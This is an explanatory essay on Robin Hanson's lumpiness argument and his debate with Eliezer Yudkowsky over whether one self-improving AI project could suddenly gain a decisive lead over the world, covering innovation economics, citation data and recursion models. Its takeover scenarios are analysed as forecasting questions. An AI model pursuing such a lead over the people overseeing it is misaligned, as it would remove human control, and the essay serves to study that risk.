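# Robin Hanson's lumpiness argument against decisive jumps in AI capability

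## What is Hanson's lumpiness argument?

Robin Hanson, an economist and former computer researcher, uses the lumpiness argument to dispute the idea that one artificial intelligence (AI) project could suddenly pull far ahead of all others. He holds that technologies improve mostly through many small contributions from many people. If AI improves the same way, no single discovery is likely to give its finder control of the world.

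His main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The two debated the question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and the institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean a rapid, local rise in which one initially weak AI improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. The AI would do this through recursive self-improvement, rewriting the algorithms it thinks with so that each gain helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky reserved that term for this process and did not apply it to people who invent better tools or methods and then use them to invent more. He envisioned a rise that would take weeks or hours and produce a system that could soon deliver technology humans would need decades to invent.

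Yudkowsky remarked that most critics object to the predicted speed of AI gains, but Hanson objected to the claim that the gains would be local. A gain is local when one project holds it, and global when it spreads across the world's projects and leaves them at similar levels. Hanson readily accepted that global growth could be fast. He thought the world economy might, within a century, shift over a few years to a growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher. But he doubted that one project would gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to overpower or outcompete all the others combined. His doubt depends on lumpiness, which is how much of the total gain from innovation comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

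### Half a dozen insights, and a firm called UberTool

The disagreement dates back to September 1998, ten years before the debate, when Hanson proposed on a mailing list a quick check on the idea that AI advances by big insights. If half a dozen insights made up most of the progress, he wrote, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. That is plainly not so, which Hanson took as a sign that many small insights matter, the kind people pick up over years of reading and practice.

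Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered with general relativity. He stated its central idea in two sentences and pointed out that understanding them takes years. Then he did more or less what Hanson had asked for, and summed up five AI systems and approaches in a line or two each. (Neural nets: catch a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.)

The reply weakens the one-page test, since the length of an idea is a poor guide to its worth or to how hard it is to absorb. It gives less support to the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky himself described science as many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones, and a reader who has memorised his five summaries still cannot build any of the five systems. He and Hanson disagreed about how much of the value lies in the few large insights, and neither had a way to measure it, though Hanson later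 suggested citation counts.

In November 2008 Hanson approached the question through a business example. He imagined a venture capitalist looking at a plan from a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The firm would spend millions on repeated rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools improve other tools all the time, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

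The nearest real counterpart Hanson knew of was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. If any group should have pulled far ahead of the others, it was this one, yet Engelbart never suggested that it would take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson (2008) doubted that travelling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" besides the key ones, and that these usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

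Engelbart is only one case, and Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting because a computer mouse is nothing like an AI that redesigns its own thinking. Still, the big-insight view has to explain why Engelbart gained no lasting lead, even though he had the big ideas years before others and a skilled team working on exactly the right plan.

The day after the Engelbart post, Hanson posted a list of factors that determine how far the best of several competing firms gets ahead of the others, whether they make lawnmowers or cell phones. The list grew to fifteen factors as readers, including Yudkowsky, made suggestions. The sixth is "Lumpy Design": the more quality depends on a few crucial choices relative to many small ones, the more it varies between firms. Unequal resources and early wins that make later wins easier also widen the gap. Shared standards narrow it, as do leaks that let competitors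 learn about the best design and copy it.

Despite the argument's name, lumpiness was only one of the factors Hanson considered. When he discussed history, he relied on a different one, how easily information leaks. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while farming and industry left far smaller gaps between winners and losers. Hanson thought the gaps shrank mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

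Two days later, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%. Lumpiness may not explain the whole gap, since Hanson also expected emulations of human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI. In the same post, he said he thought they agreed that hand-coding would draw on a few big insights and many little ones, so their disagreement was over how much each kind would contribute.

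### Content over architecture

By early December, Hanson had narrowed the question to the roles of architecture and content in AI progress. He and Yudkowsky agreed to use "architecture" for a mind's general design, meaning its most important and least modular features, and "content" for the many small pieces of specific knowledge and skill that developers can add one at a time. Hanson wrote that if AI improves mostly by accumulating content, and developers share standards and trade with one another, the whole industry might grow very fast, but it is hard to imagine one project getting vastly ahead of the others.

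For a foom, then, architecture has to matter a great deal, and there have to be many powerful architectural insights for one project to find quickly. Hanson calculated that twenty insights in a row, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would improve it by a factor of about a million (2²⁰), which he thought was nowhere near enough. The world has nearly ten billion people, so he reckoned that a system able to take it over would need something like ten billion times the capacity of one person. That takes about thirty-three doublings for an AI that starts level with a human, and Hanson presumed it would start well below that.

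Hanson's favourite source for the view that content matters more than architecture was Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s had built Eurisko, a program that improved its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from it that architecture is overrated and that AI systems learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. He went on to found Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson argued that since Yudkowsky thought so highly of Eurisko, he should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

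Yudkowsky would have none of it. He had already told Hanson in 1998 that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed its major goals, and in 2008 he called its contents almost entirely fake knowledge: English words turned into tokens that connect to nothing. Intelligence, on his view, is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insights. (Years later he would cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without studying human games.)

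I think most readers would now agree that Cyc is weak support for Hanson's side, and he conceded at the time that it held only a small fraction of common sense. But his point does not depend on Cyc succeeding. He told Yudkowsky that "content" included anything within an architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well, not just facts such as the capital of France. People inherit such content through their genes and then learn more from parents and teachers. An AI could in principle acquire it without people typing it in, and we would still have to ask how much of the AI's ability came from content.

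Two later posts make the same argument by analogy. Hanson (2010), in *Is The City-ularity Near?*, began with the land around New York, which was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002. It is worth so much mainly because of how the city is organised, which nobody understands at a deep level. Yet nobody fears that some genius will discover the mathematical theory of cities, design a perfect one, collect trillions in rent and conquer the world with the proceeds. Hanson's explanation was that making a city work is mostly a matter of getting lots of details right. He argued that minds are also vast structures of interdependent parts, and that no one ever knows enough to redesign one wholesale.

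Hanson's argument depends on the claim that there is no super theory of minds, just as there is none of cities, but he asserts this without defending it. His point that redesign is hard has more support, though a programmer can copy a mind design, alter it and discard the failures far more easily than a mayor can do the same with a city. The underlying claim is modest. According to a comment below the post, apparently Hanson's own, a few innovations have been unusually lumpy, but most have come from many small gains.

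Hanson (2011) argued in *The Betterness Explosion* that when people call a machine or a company intelligent, they mean that it has a great many useful mental capacities, not a single capacity called intelligence. Making it smarter means improving a wide range of these capacities, and there is generally no quick way to do that. He compared this to betterness, since nobody expects a grand unified theory of betterness that would make its discoverer healthier, richer, sexier and better at discovering further betterness. He allowed an exception for a mind that something has impaired across the board, as a drug might, because removing the obstacle would improve many abilities at once. This exception is larger than he seems to have thought, because someone who believes that existing designs all share one bad flaw can use it to argue that fixing the flaw would bring the same broad improvement.

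### The five reasons

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Afterwards, Hanson (2011) wrote the most compact statement of his view in *Debating Yudkowsky*. He said the key issue is how chunky and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one team to find an insight so strong that its AI then searches for further insights better than all the other teams combined. The AI must then restructure itself around the next insight and continue until it can out-learn the rest of the world within weeks.

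Hanson excluded one class of advantage from the start. Silicon is faster than neurons, and a program can modify its own code where a brain cannot, but every competing AI team has these benefits. They may separate machines from people. They do not separate one AI project from another, so they do not count as lumps. (Teams can of course differ in how much hardware they can afford. That is unequal resources, another factor on the 2008 list.)

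He then gave five reasons to think powerful architectural insights are rare. The first comes from research on innovation, which in his summary finds that most value comes from many small innovations. Innovations with a wider scope are rarer and usually need many small supporting ones, and intelligence has about the widest scope possible. The rest of the argument depends on this first reason.

His second reason is historical. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each let populations grow faster, without any immediate jump in the population they could support. Hanson inferred that the key to all three was a better way to spread innovations, and that any gains in brain architecture must also have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. Three events are a small sample, and the inference about brains is a guess at a mechanism.

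The third is testimony from older AI researchers, who say that new architectural ideas are almost always rearrangements of old ones. The fourth is Lenat's conclusion from Eurisko that content is the bottleneck. The fifth is Hanson's reading of AI's record up to 2011. Most successes came when hardware grew cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and the recent big ones came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

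One of Yudkowsky's arguments in the debate was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees despite being closely related to them, which suggests that a small change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture, which yields little until a species has enough support for it and a great deal afterwards, so no big architectural difference is necessary. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the things that could change Hanson's view of intelligence include examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

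### The argument in premises

Hanson never set the argument out formally. Put together from the posts, it runs roughly as follows.

1. In most fields, the greater part of the gain from innovation comes from many small advances by many people, and only a small part from a few large ones.
2. AI is like other fields in this respect. Its progress depends mostly on accumulated content, and powerful architectural insights are rare.
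3. Advantages open to every team, such as faster hardware, do not put one team ahead of another.
4. So a project can get far ahead only by holding a great many advances that its rivals lack.
5. Ideas leak. Rivals copy, buy or rediscover most advances before any one project can pile up enough of them.
6. Therefore a single project is unlikely to go from a tiny share of the world's capability to a decisive lead.

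Premise 5 is not among the five reasons of 2011, although the conclusion needs it. A project that found small ideas faster than anyone else and kept them all secret could build up a large lead without any lumps. *Debating Yudkowsky* assumes leaking only in passing, where Hanson describes the rival teams as sharing their results. He was more open about it later in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson writes there that believers in a local explosion need a powerful set of innovations that one team can find first "and then keep secret from others for long enough". He rejects both parts of this requirement, and rejecting either one is enough to block the scenario.

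When progress comes from many small advances, leads between teams tend to be small because the teams' luck averages out. Suppose a design needs N equally valuable ideas, and each team finds each idea independently with probability one half. The number a team finds then averages N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2. The typical spread between teams, relative to the average, is therefore 1/√N, which shrinks as N grows.

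With N = 4, the spread is 50%. One team in sixteen finds all four ideas and has twice the average, and one in sixteen finds none. With N = 1,000, the spread is about 3%, and the luckiest of a hundred teams will probably be only about 8% above average. Leaks shrink the spread further. If each team also copies half of the ideas it missed, the spread falls to about 29% for four ideas and under 2% for a thousand.

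Gains in this example add up, whereas in Hanson's picture of twenty doublings they multiply, so luck produces larger gaps between teams. If each team finds each of the twenty with probability one half, a team one standard deviation above the average has a system nearly five times as effective as the typical one. If the same millionfold gain is divided into 1,000 ideas worth about 1.4% each, a team with the same luck has an advantage of only about 25%. Smaller ideas therefore still limit how far luck can put one team ahead, though not as much as the 3% suggests. Both versions assume that finding one idea does nothing to help a team find the next, which Yudkowsky denies in his argument from recursion.

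## Does innovation come mostly in small steps, and can citations show it?

Hanson's first premise is about innovation in general, and he has usually supported it by appealing to a "vast literature" rather than to particular studies. The literature exists, but its findings are mixed. Economists who followed a single industry's costs over decades tend to find that small improvements matter at least as much as famous inventions, while those who asked which inventions make money find that a few earn most of it.

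### Rayon, gasoline and patents

In the early 1960s, the chemical company DuPont gave the economist Samuel Hollander access to thirty years of cost records from its rayon plants. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, found that a very high proportion of the rise in productivity came from technical change rather than from the plants growing bigger. Hanson's premise also requires that most of the technical changes were small.

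Oil refining gives more direct evidence. Refiners "crack" heavy oil into gasoline. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) traced nine commercial cracking processes introduced between 1913 and 1950. After a burst of new processes around 1920, companies spent most of the decade improving equipment and building larger plants. Enos judged these improvements "as significant as the innovations themselves" by almost any measure except originality.

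*Managing process innovation through incremental improvements* (1994), a later study of the same industry, compared the return from a radical new refining process with the return from the changes that followed, and found that the later changes returned more. According to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than existing processes when it appeared in 1942. Its value came from fifty years of improvements that were each less clever than the original idea.

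This is decent support for Hanson, though most of it comes from one industry, and Enos's own verdict is closer to "half" than to "most". The improvements to fluid cracking would also have been worthless without fluid cracking, which was itself worth little without them, so any division of the gain between them is partly a convention. Hanson stresses that big innovations depend on small ones, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he added that the need for small supporting insights smooths the overall pace. Yudkowsky could stress instead that many small improvements may all have to wait for one big idea.

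The best-known evidence on the financial returns from inventions comes from Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff's *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), which examined eight sets of data on inventions by companies and universities. Depending on the set, the most profitable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns.

Patent studies leave out improvements too minor for anyone to patent, which are the ones that mattered in the refineries. They also measure what the owner earned, which can differ greatly from what the invention was worth to everyone else. Even so, a range of 48% to 93% is hard to reconcile with the loose claim that most value comes from small innovations. Hanson's premise still holds in a narrower form. The top tenth of inventions may take most of the value, but if there are many inventions, a tenth of them is still a lot, and no single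 one need account for much of the value.

Growth theory does not settle the matter, because it treats the size of the steps as something to measure. Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a set of draft notes, summarises a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum in which researchers draw ideas at random and keep the best one so far. What happens next depends on how common extremely good ideas are:

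- If the quality of ideas has an exponential (thin) tail, the best idea after *n* draws improves roughly as the logarithm of *n*. Each new record adds about the same amount on average, so the steps shrink relative to the level already reached.
- If the tail is a Pareto (thick) one, the chance that a new record beats the old one by at least a factor θ is θ^(−α), however good the old record was. With α = 2, one new record in four at least doubles the previous best. With α = 5, only one in thirty-two does.

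Hanson's picture fits a thin tail or a high α, and Yudkowsky's fits a low one.

### Jumps in the historical record

In the 2019 interview, Hanson recalled that records for the best locomotive since about 1800 rose fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues searched for technologies that looked likely to have jumped and gathered historical data on 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the price of books.

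They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is a hundred years' worth of progress in five years, so it counts as a 95-year jump. They called a jump large if it was at least a hundred years, and robust if they judged that the new point clearly broke with the earlier trend.

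*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that produced large, robust jumps. One was the Pyramid of Djoser, which the Egyptians built to 62.5 metres after the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13. Another was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, although it took 16 hours to send 98 words and a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. A third was the first nuclear weapons, which needed a critical mass of material to work at all. The others were a second telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a giant German gun, the intercontinental missile, a superconductor and an enormous steamship.

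The share of total progress that came from such jumps, the measure most relevant to lumpiness, averaged 14% across all the trends and 38% across those with at least one jump. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because Grace and her colleagues went looking for jumps. On these numbers, most technological progress is gradual, as Hanson said, though trends with a big jump are not extremely rare.

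The jumps also cluster in measures that matter less. If jumps from unclear trends are included, the survey found 39 large ones, and 32 of them were in simple features of a product, such as the size of a ship. There were none among the six trends that tracked how well a product did its job. The steamship, the *Great Eastern*, shows the difference. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, some 400 years ahead of the trend, and it ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it. (The 400 years also assume steady exponential growth. Ship sizes had been accelerating, and against an accelerating curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.)

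Two of the survey's topics were in AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and error rates in an image recognition contest. Neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, though the contest had only two years of earlier results from which to estimate that rate.

### The citation test

In March 2018, Hanson proposed a test aimed at machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Yudkowsky had just offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big research gain, like one big earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of how such events vary in size. Two in a row, he said, would be stronger evidence. His reply works only for people whose estimate already allowed for an occasional huge gain, since anyone who had thought such gains nearly impossible should change their mind after one.

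Hanson said he would also change his mind if citations in machine learning were unusually lumpy. Bigger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have lumpier citations. Citations are spread in much the same way in most fields. If machine learning were an exception, even only in the previous five years, there should be enough papers to show it. Hanson expected its citations to be about as unequal as those of most fields throughout history.

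Hanson relied on a pattern reported in *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008). Citation rates differ so much between fields that a paper with 100 citations is about fifty times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. But when Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year, the distributions for 14 fields were nearly identical. The shared distribution was close to a lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. The variance of the logarithms was 1.3.

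A lognormal with that variance is very unequal. The top papers' share of all citations is Φ(σ − z), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms (√1.3, or 1.14), z is the cutoff for the top group in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x. The top 10% of papers (z = 1.28) therefore get Φ(−0.14), or 44% of citations, and the top 1% (z = 2.33) get 12%.

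Yet the most cited of 10,000 papers typically has about forty times the average number of citations, which is only 0.4% of the total. The share was almost the same in a real case. Microbiology journals published 9,761 papers in 1999, which received about 210,000 citations in total. The most cited paper received 803, or 0.38%.

A distribution can therefore be highly unequal without any one item dominating it, which is the best way to make sense of Hanson's 2019 remark that citations are "not that lumpy". But the top item's share depends on how many items there are. On the same curve, the top paper out of 100 would get about 9% of the citations. If only a hundred or so ideas matter for building a powerful AI, the best of them could be a sizeable lump even though the curve is ordinary.

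The wiki page *Lumpiness* raises a related doubt, which is that the argument for a foom might hold even if AI were only as lumpy as everything else. The citation test cannot settle this, because it can only show that machine learning is about as lumpy as other fields. Hanson still has to show that this much lumpiness is too little for one project to get far ahead.

### How universal is the curve?

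Evidence against the common curve had been published before Hanson used it. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields, compared with the 14 that Radicchi and colleagues had checked. If all fields shared one curve, about 10% of the papers in each should rank among the top 10% overall, after adjusting for the field's average. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. Much of the disagreement came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. Without those papers, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9–11% range, compared with 14 expected.

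Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, then examined nearly three million papers in 172 fields. They concluded that the single curve is a very good approximation but not strictly correct, because citations are more spread out in some fields than in others. In software engineering, their measure of spread was 1.19, against about 0.85 in a typical field, and it stayed above 1 for almost thirty years. The field nearest to AI in the original 14 was cybernetics, with just 704 papers.

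Computer science is also unusual in that much of its research appears at conferences instead of in journals. Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, counted citations to papers from 1999 in both. The most-cited journal paper had 0.9% of all journal citations, about twice what the lognormal predicts. The most-cited conference paper had 2,707 of 38,837 conference citations, or 7%, about sixteen times the prediction. More than half of the conference papers had no citations.

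One paper in one year could be a fluke. But machine learning researchers rely heavily on conferences, so a test that used only journals could miss the lumps it was meant to detect.

### What recent papers show

Some newer data come close to what Hanson asked for. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured citation inequality in computer science with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper is cited equally often and approaches 1 when a single paper has nearly all the citations. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 and fell slightly. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025.

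So Hanson's expectation probably fitted the data available in early 2018, and the change came afterwards. It is less clear whether this change counts against him. Lu and colleagues grouped citations by the year of the citing paper, so the rise may partly reflect everyone citing the same few older papers. A proper test would follow papers from a single year and compare them with papers from other sciences over the same period, since citations may have become more unequal everywhere.

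*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, and finds that citations are more unequal among the AI papers in every field it covers. The top 20% of the AI papers get about 80% of the citations, and the top half get 95%. But most of these papers apply AI to other sciences, and Franceschet found almost exactly the same shares in computer science journals from 1999, long before the recent AI boom.

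The table converts these measurements into lognormal curves. Real citations follow a lognormal only roughly, so every row after the first is an approximation.

| Data | Variance of the logarithm | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% | Share of the largest of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common curve (Radicchi and colleagues) | 1.3 | 44% | 12% | 0.4% |
| Computer science before 2017 (Lu and colleagues) | 1.4 | 46% | 13% | 0.5% |
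| Computer science at its peak (Lu and colleagues) | 2.1 | 56% | 19% | 0.8% |
| Software engineering (Radicchi and Castellano) | 2.5 | 62% | 23% | 1.2% |
| Most unequal invention data (Scherer and Harhoff) | 7.6 | 93% | 67% | 9% |

Computer science became lumpier after 2017, but on these figures its most-cited paper still has less than 1% of the citations. The last row challenges Hanson's argument most, because if the value of AI ideas is spread like the returns in the most unequal of Scherer and Harhoff's data sets, one idea in 10,000 could be worth about a tenth of the total.

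### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

All of this assumes that citations reveal how big an advance is. Within days of publishing his post, Hanson added that citations might instead depend on an advance's rank within its field. The best idea might be worth a thousand times the tenth best in one field and twice as much in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best idea most, the next best a little less, and so on, the two fields will have identical citation curves despite very different lumpiness. Hanson thought this would be surprising, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before he believed it.

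The review article from which Hanson took the common curve also described a model in which papers gain citations partly because they already have many. If academics in every field cite this way, the curves could look similar whatever the size of the ideas. One reader of Hanson's post made a similar point, suggesting that the curve is constant because nearly all citations come from the same kind of institution. By 2019 Hanson had softened his view a little, allowing that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not reveal.

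Waltman and colleagues found differences between fields that persisted from 1994 to 1999. This is evidence against the pure rank theory, under which every field would have the same curve. They suggested that impact may really be more concentrated in some fields than in others. If so, citations could still measure lumpiness, but there would be less of the uniformity across fields that Hanson was relying on.

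Citations may also be a poor guide to value. Radicchi and colleagues warned that a paper with a higher relative count is not necessarily more important, and that authors often cite work for reasons unrelated to its merit. In recent AI, fashion is an obvious reason. Lu and colleagues found that over half of the moves computer scientists made between subfields ended in AI, and they read the growing inequality as a sign of narrowing attention. A crowd of newcomers citing the same famous papers would raise the Gini coefficient even if the ideas in those papers were no bigger than before. This objection weakens a failed citation test as much as a passed one.

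Another reader argued that the most alarming advances in software would be kept secret, as advances in nuclear warheads are, and so would collect no citations. Hanson answered that the people who call recent progress lumpy point to published results, so it is fair to look for lumps there. That is a sound reply to Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero, but it doesn't rule out a large lump that a company has kept secret, which is the kind that would give one project a lead.

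In his last addition to the post, a few days later, Hanson suggested looking at patents instead, and asked whether their value is more unequal in computing and AI than elsewhere. Patent values would measure financial value more directly than citations do, but patents, like papers, leave out ideas that companies keep secret.

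## Do small steps stop one project from pulling far ahead?

Even if AI improves through many small advances, one project might gain a decisive lead. Each of its advances could speed up the next, or a small head start could bring a large advantage. Hanson's premise about innovation is therefore not enough on its own to establish his conclusion.

### Gains that produce further gains

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a foom was recursion. In ordinary technical progress, people improve their products while their own brains stay much the same, so capability is roughly a function of time, y = f(t). Once an AI redesigns itself, its rate of progress depends on how capable it already is, dy/dt = f(y), so a small gain also brings the next one sooner.

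How much sooner depends on what the AI has improved. If a component supplies 5% of a system's performance, making it 50% better improves the whole system by 2.5%. If the component supplies half, the same improvement adds 25%. On this reasoning, better tools for engineers, such as Engelbart's, improve overall performance only slightly as long as most of it still comes from the engineers' brains.

A 25% gain in the whole system leads to an explosion only if the improved system can keep improving the component by enough. Suppose each 1% gain in the whole lets it make the component another 1% better. If the component supplies half the performance, a 50% improvement leads to further improvements of 25%, 12.5% and so on, for a total of 100% including the first. If the component supplies 5%, the total is under 53%. To keep the improvements from shrinking, each 1% gain in the whole must lead to at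 least a 2% improvement in the larger component, or 20% in the smaller one.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared this return to *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. In the first self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

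If the return on an AI's improvements is below 1, self-improvement dies out, and if it is far above 1, the AI's capability grows explosively. If it is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, which compounds steadily with no single agent contributing more than a tiny fraction. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this last view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

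According to a later summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either stall or improve explosively ("foom") when applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. Hanson replied that economies already contain such feedback loops, in which one kind of growth enables others, without an explosion.

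His reply shows that a loop can stay in the supposedly narrow middle range for a long time. But human brains have been a nearly fixed part of that loop. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) addresses the claim that chip-making is already recursive because engineers design chips on computers. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He admitted he could not answer, but these are the right questions, because the answers would show how much of the work the computers do.

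As AI takes over more of its own development, the fixed human part shrinks and the return should rise. How far it will rise is an empirical question that neither man could settle from history. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where progress explodes, merely speeds up or fizzles. Researchers still disagree about which to expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

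### Does recursion widen a lead?

An explosion could still be global. Imagine two projects that follow the same equation, dy/dt = yᵖ, and learn nothing from each other. One starts 10% ahead. What happens to its lead depends on the exponent *p*, which describes how strongly capability speeds up further progress:

- With *p* = ½, the lead shrinks to under 2% by the time the trailing project has grown 36-fold.
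- With *p* = 1, both projects grow exponentially and the lead stays at 10% forever.
- With *p* = 2, the leader is 11 times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has grown tenfold.

None of these curves contains a jump. With *p* = 2, a project pulls far ahead without finding any large insight, so small steps alone do not keep its rivals close. The leader pulls away only if capability speeds up progress more than proportionally, so recursion alone is not enough. If the projects share what they learn, so that both gain the same amount at each moment, the relative lead shrinks whatever the exponent.

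Hanson's conclusion therefore depends heavily on leaks and trade. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, challenged this using Hanson's favourite technology, human brain emulations. Shulman argued that the first project with cheap emulations would get far more from each dollar of research spending than its rivals. Selling the technology would end the project's monopoly, so he argued that it would do better to keep the emulations and use them to make improved ones.

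In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, the economist James Miller replied to Shulman that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Hanson replied that a firm keeping a product to itself gives up what others would have paid for it, and that self-supplying conglomerates are usually less efficient than separate firms. These are good reasons to expect ordinary companies to sell their products, but they are weaker for a company whose product speeds up its own research, because the revenue it gives up by waiting may be small compared with what it expects to gain.

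### Chimpanzees, farms and factories

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the universe up to the arrival of humans. The Believer predicts that these new animals will soon design complex machines. The Skeptic answers that chimpanzees share 95% of the humans' genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer can't say exactly why this is wrong, but suggests that one missing gear might be the difference between walking and flying.

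Hanson uses culture to explain humans' rise without one big improvement in brain design, but the change in results was still sudden. A modest change in brains may still be enough to let one species take over the planet.

His other reply is stronger. Useful genes cannot easily cross from one species to another, so the innovations in early human brains could spread only as humans spread. But humans can learn innovations from one another by imitating and talking, which has limited how much the first people to find an innovation gain from it. Hanson asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

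Yudkowsky answered that an AI would improve mainly by rewriting its own thinking, and that a human could not install a ready-made better cortex even if AIs traded such improvements among themselves. This gives humans a reason to worry about AIs in general, but it does not explain why one AI would leave the others behind. Hanson pressed him on this, asking why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest and why that AI would fight when it could trade.

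Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past transitions to compare with AI. Hanson relied on farming and industry, whose gains had spread more widely than those of earlier transitions. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two previous times something had taken over the world, and explicitly excluded farming and industry from those two.

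The cases each person chose favour that person's view. The record fits a long trend towards wider sharing, but it fits equally well with a division between biological changes, which rivals could not copy, and cultural ones, which they could. There are too few events to decide between these readings. On either reading, it matters how easily rivals can copy an AI's improvements. Software is far easier to copy than a brain, provided that its owner releases it or fails to guard it.

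### Thresholds

Small improvements can also add up to a sudden change when a system needs to reach some minimum level before it works at all. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the Chicago reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. Every layer was a small addition, but only after the last one could the reaction keep itself going. A nuclear bomb is a more violent case, with a *k* of perhaps 2.3. (The jump that AI Impacts recorded for the first bombs was in explosive power for their weight, not per dollar.)

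Reliability can produce similar thresholds in software. If a job has 100 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job about three times in 100,000. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Customers can therefore see a useless product become useful even though engineers tracking errors per step see only steady progress.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 might lead to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society, though the rate of improvement was the same.

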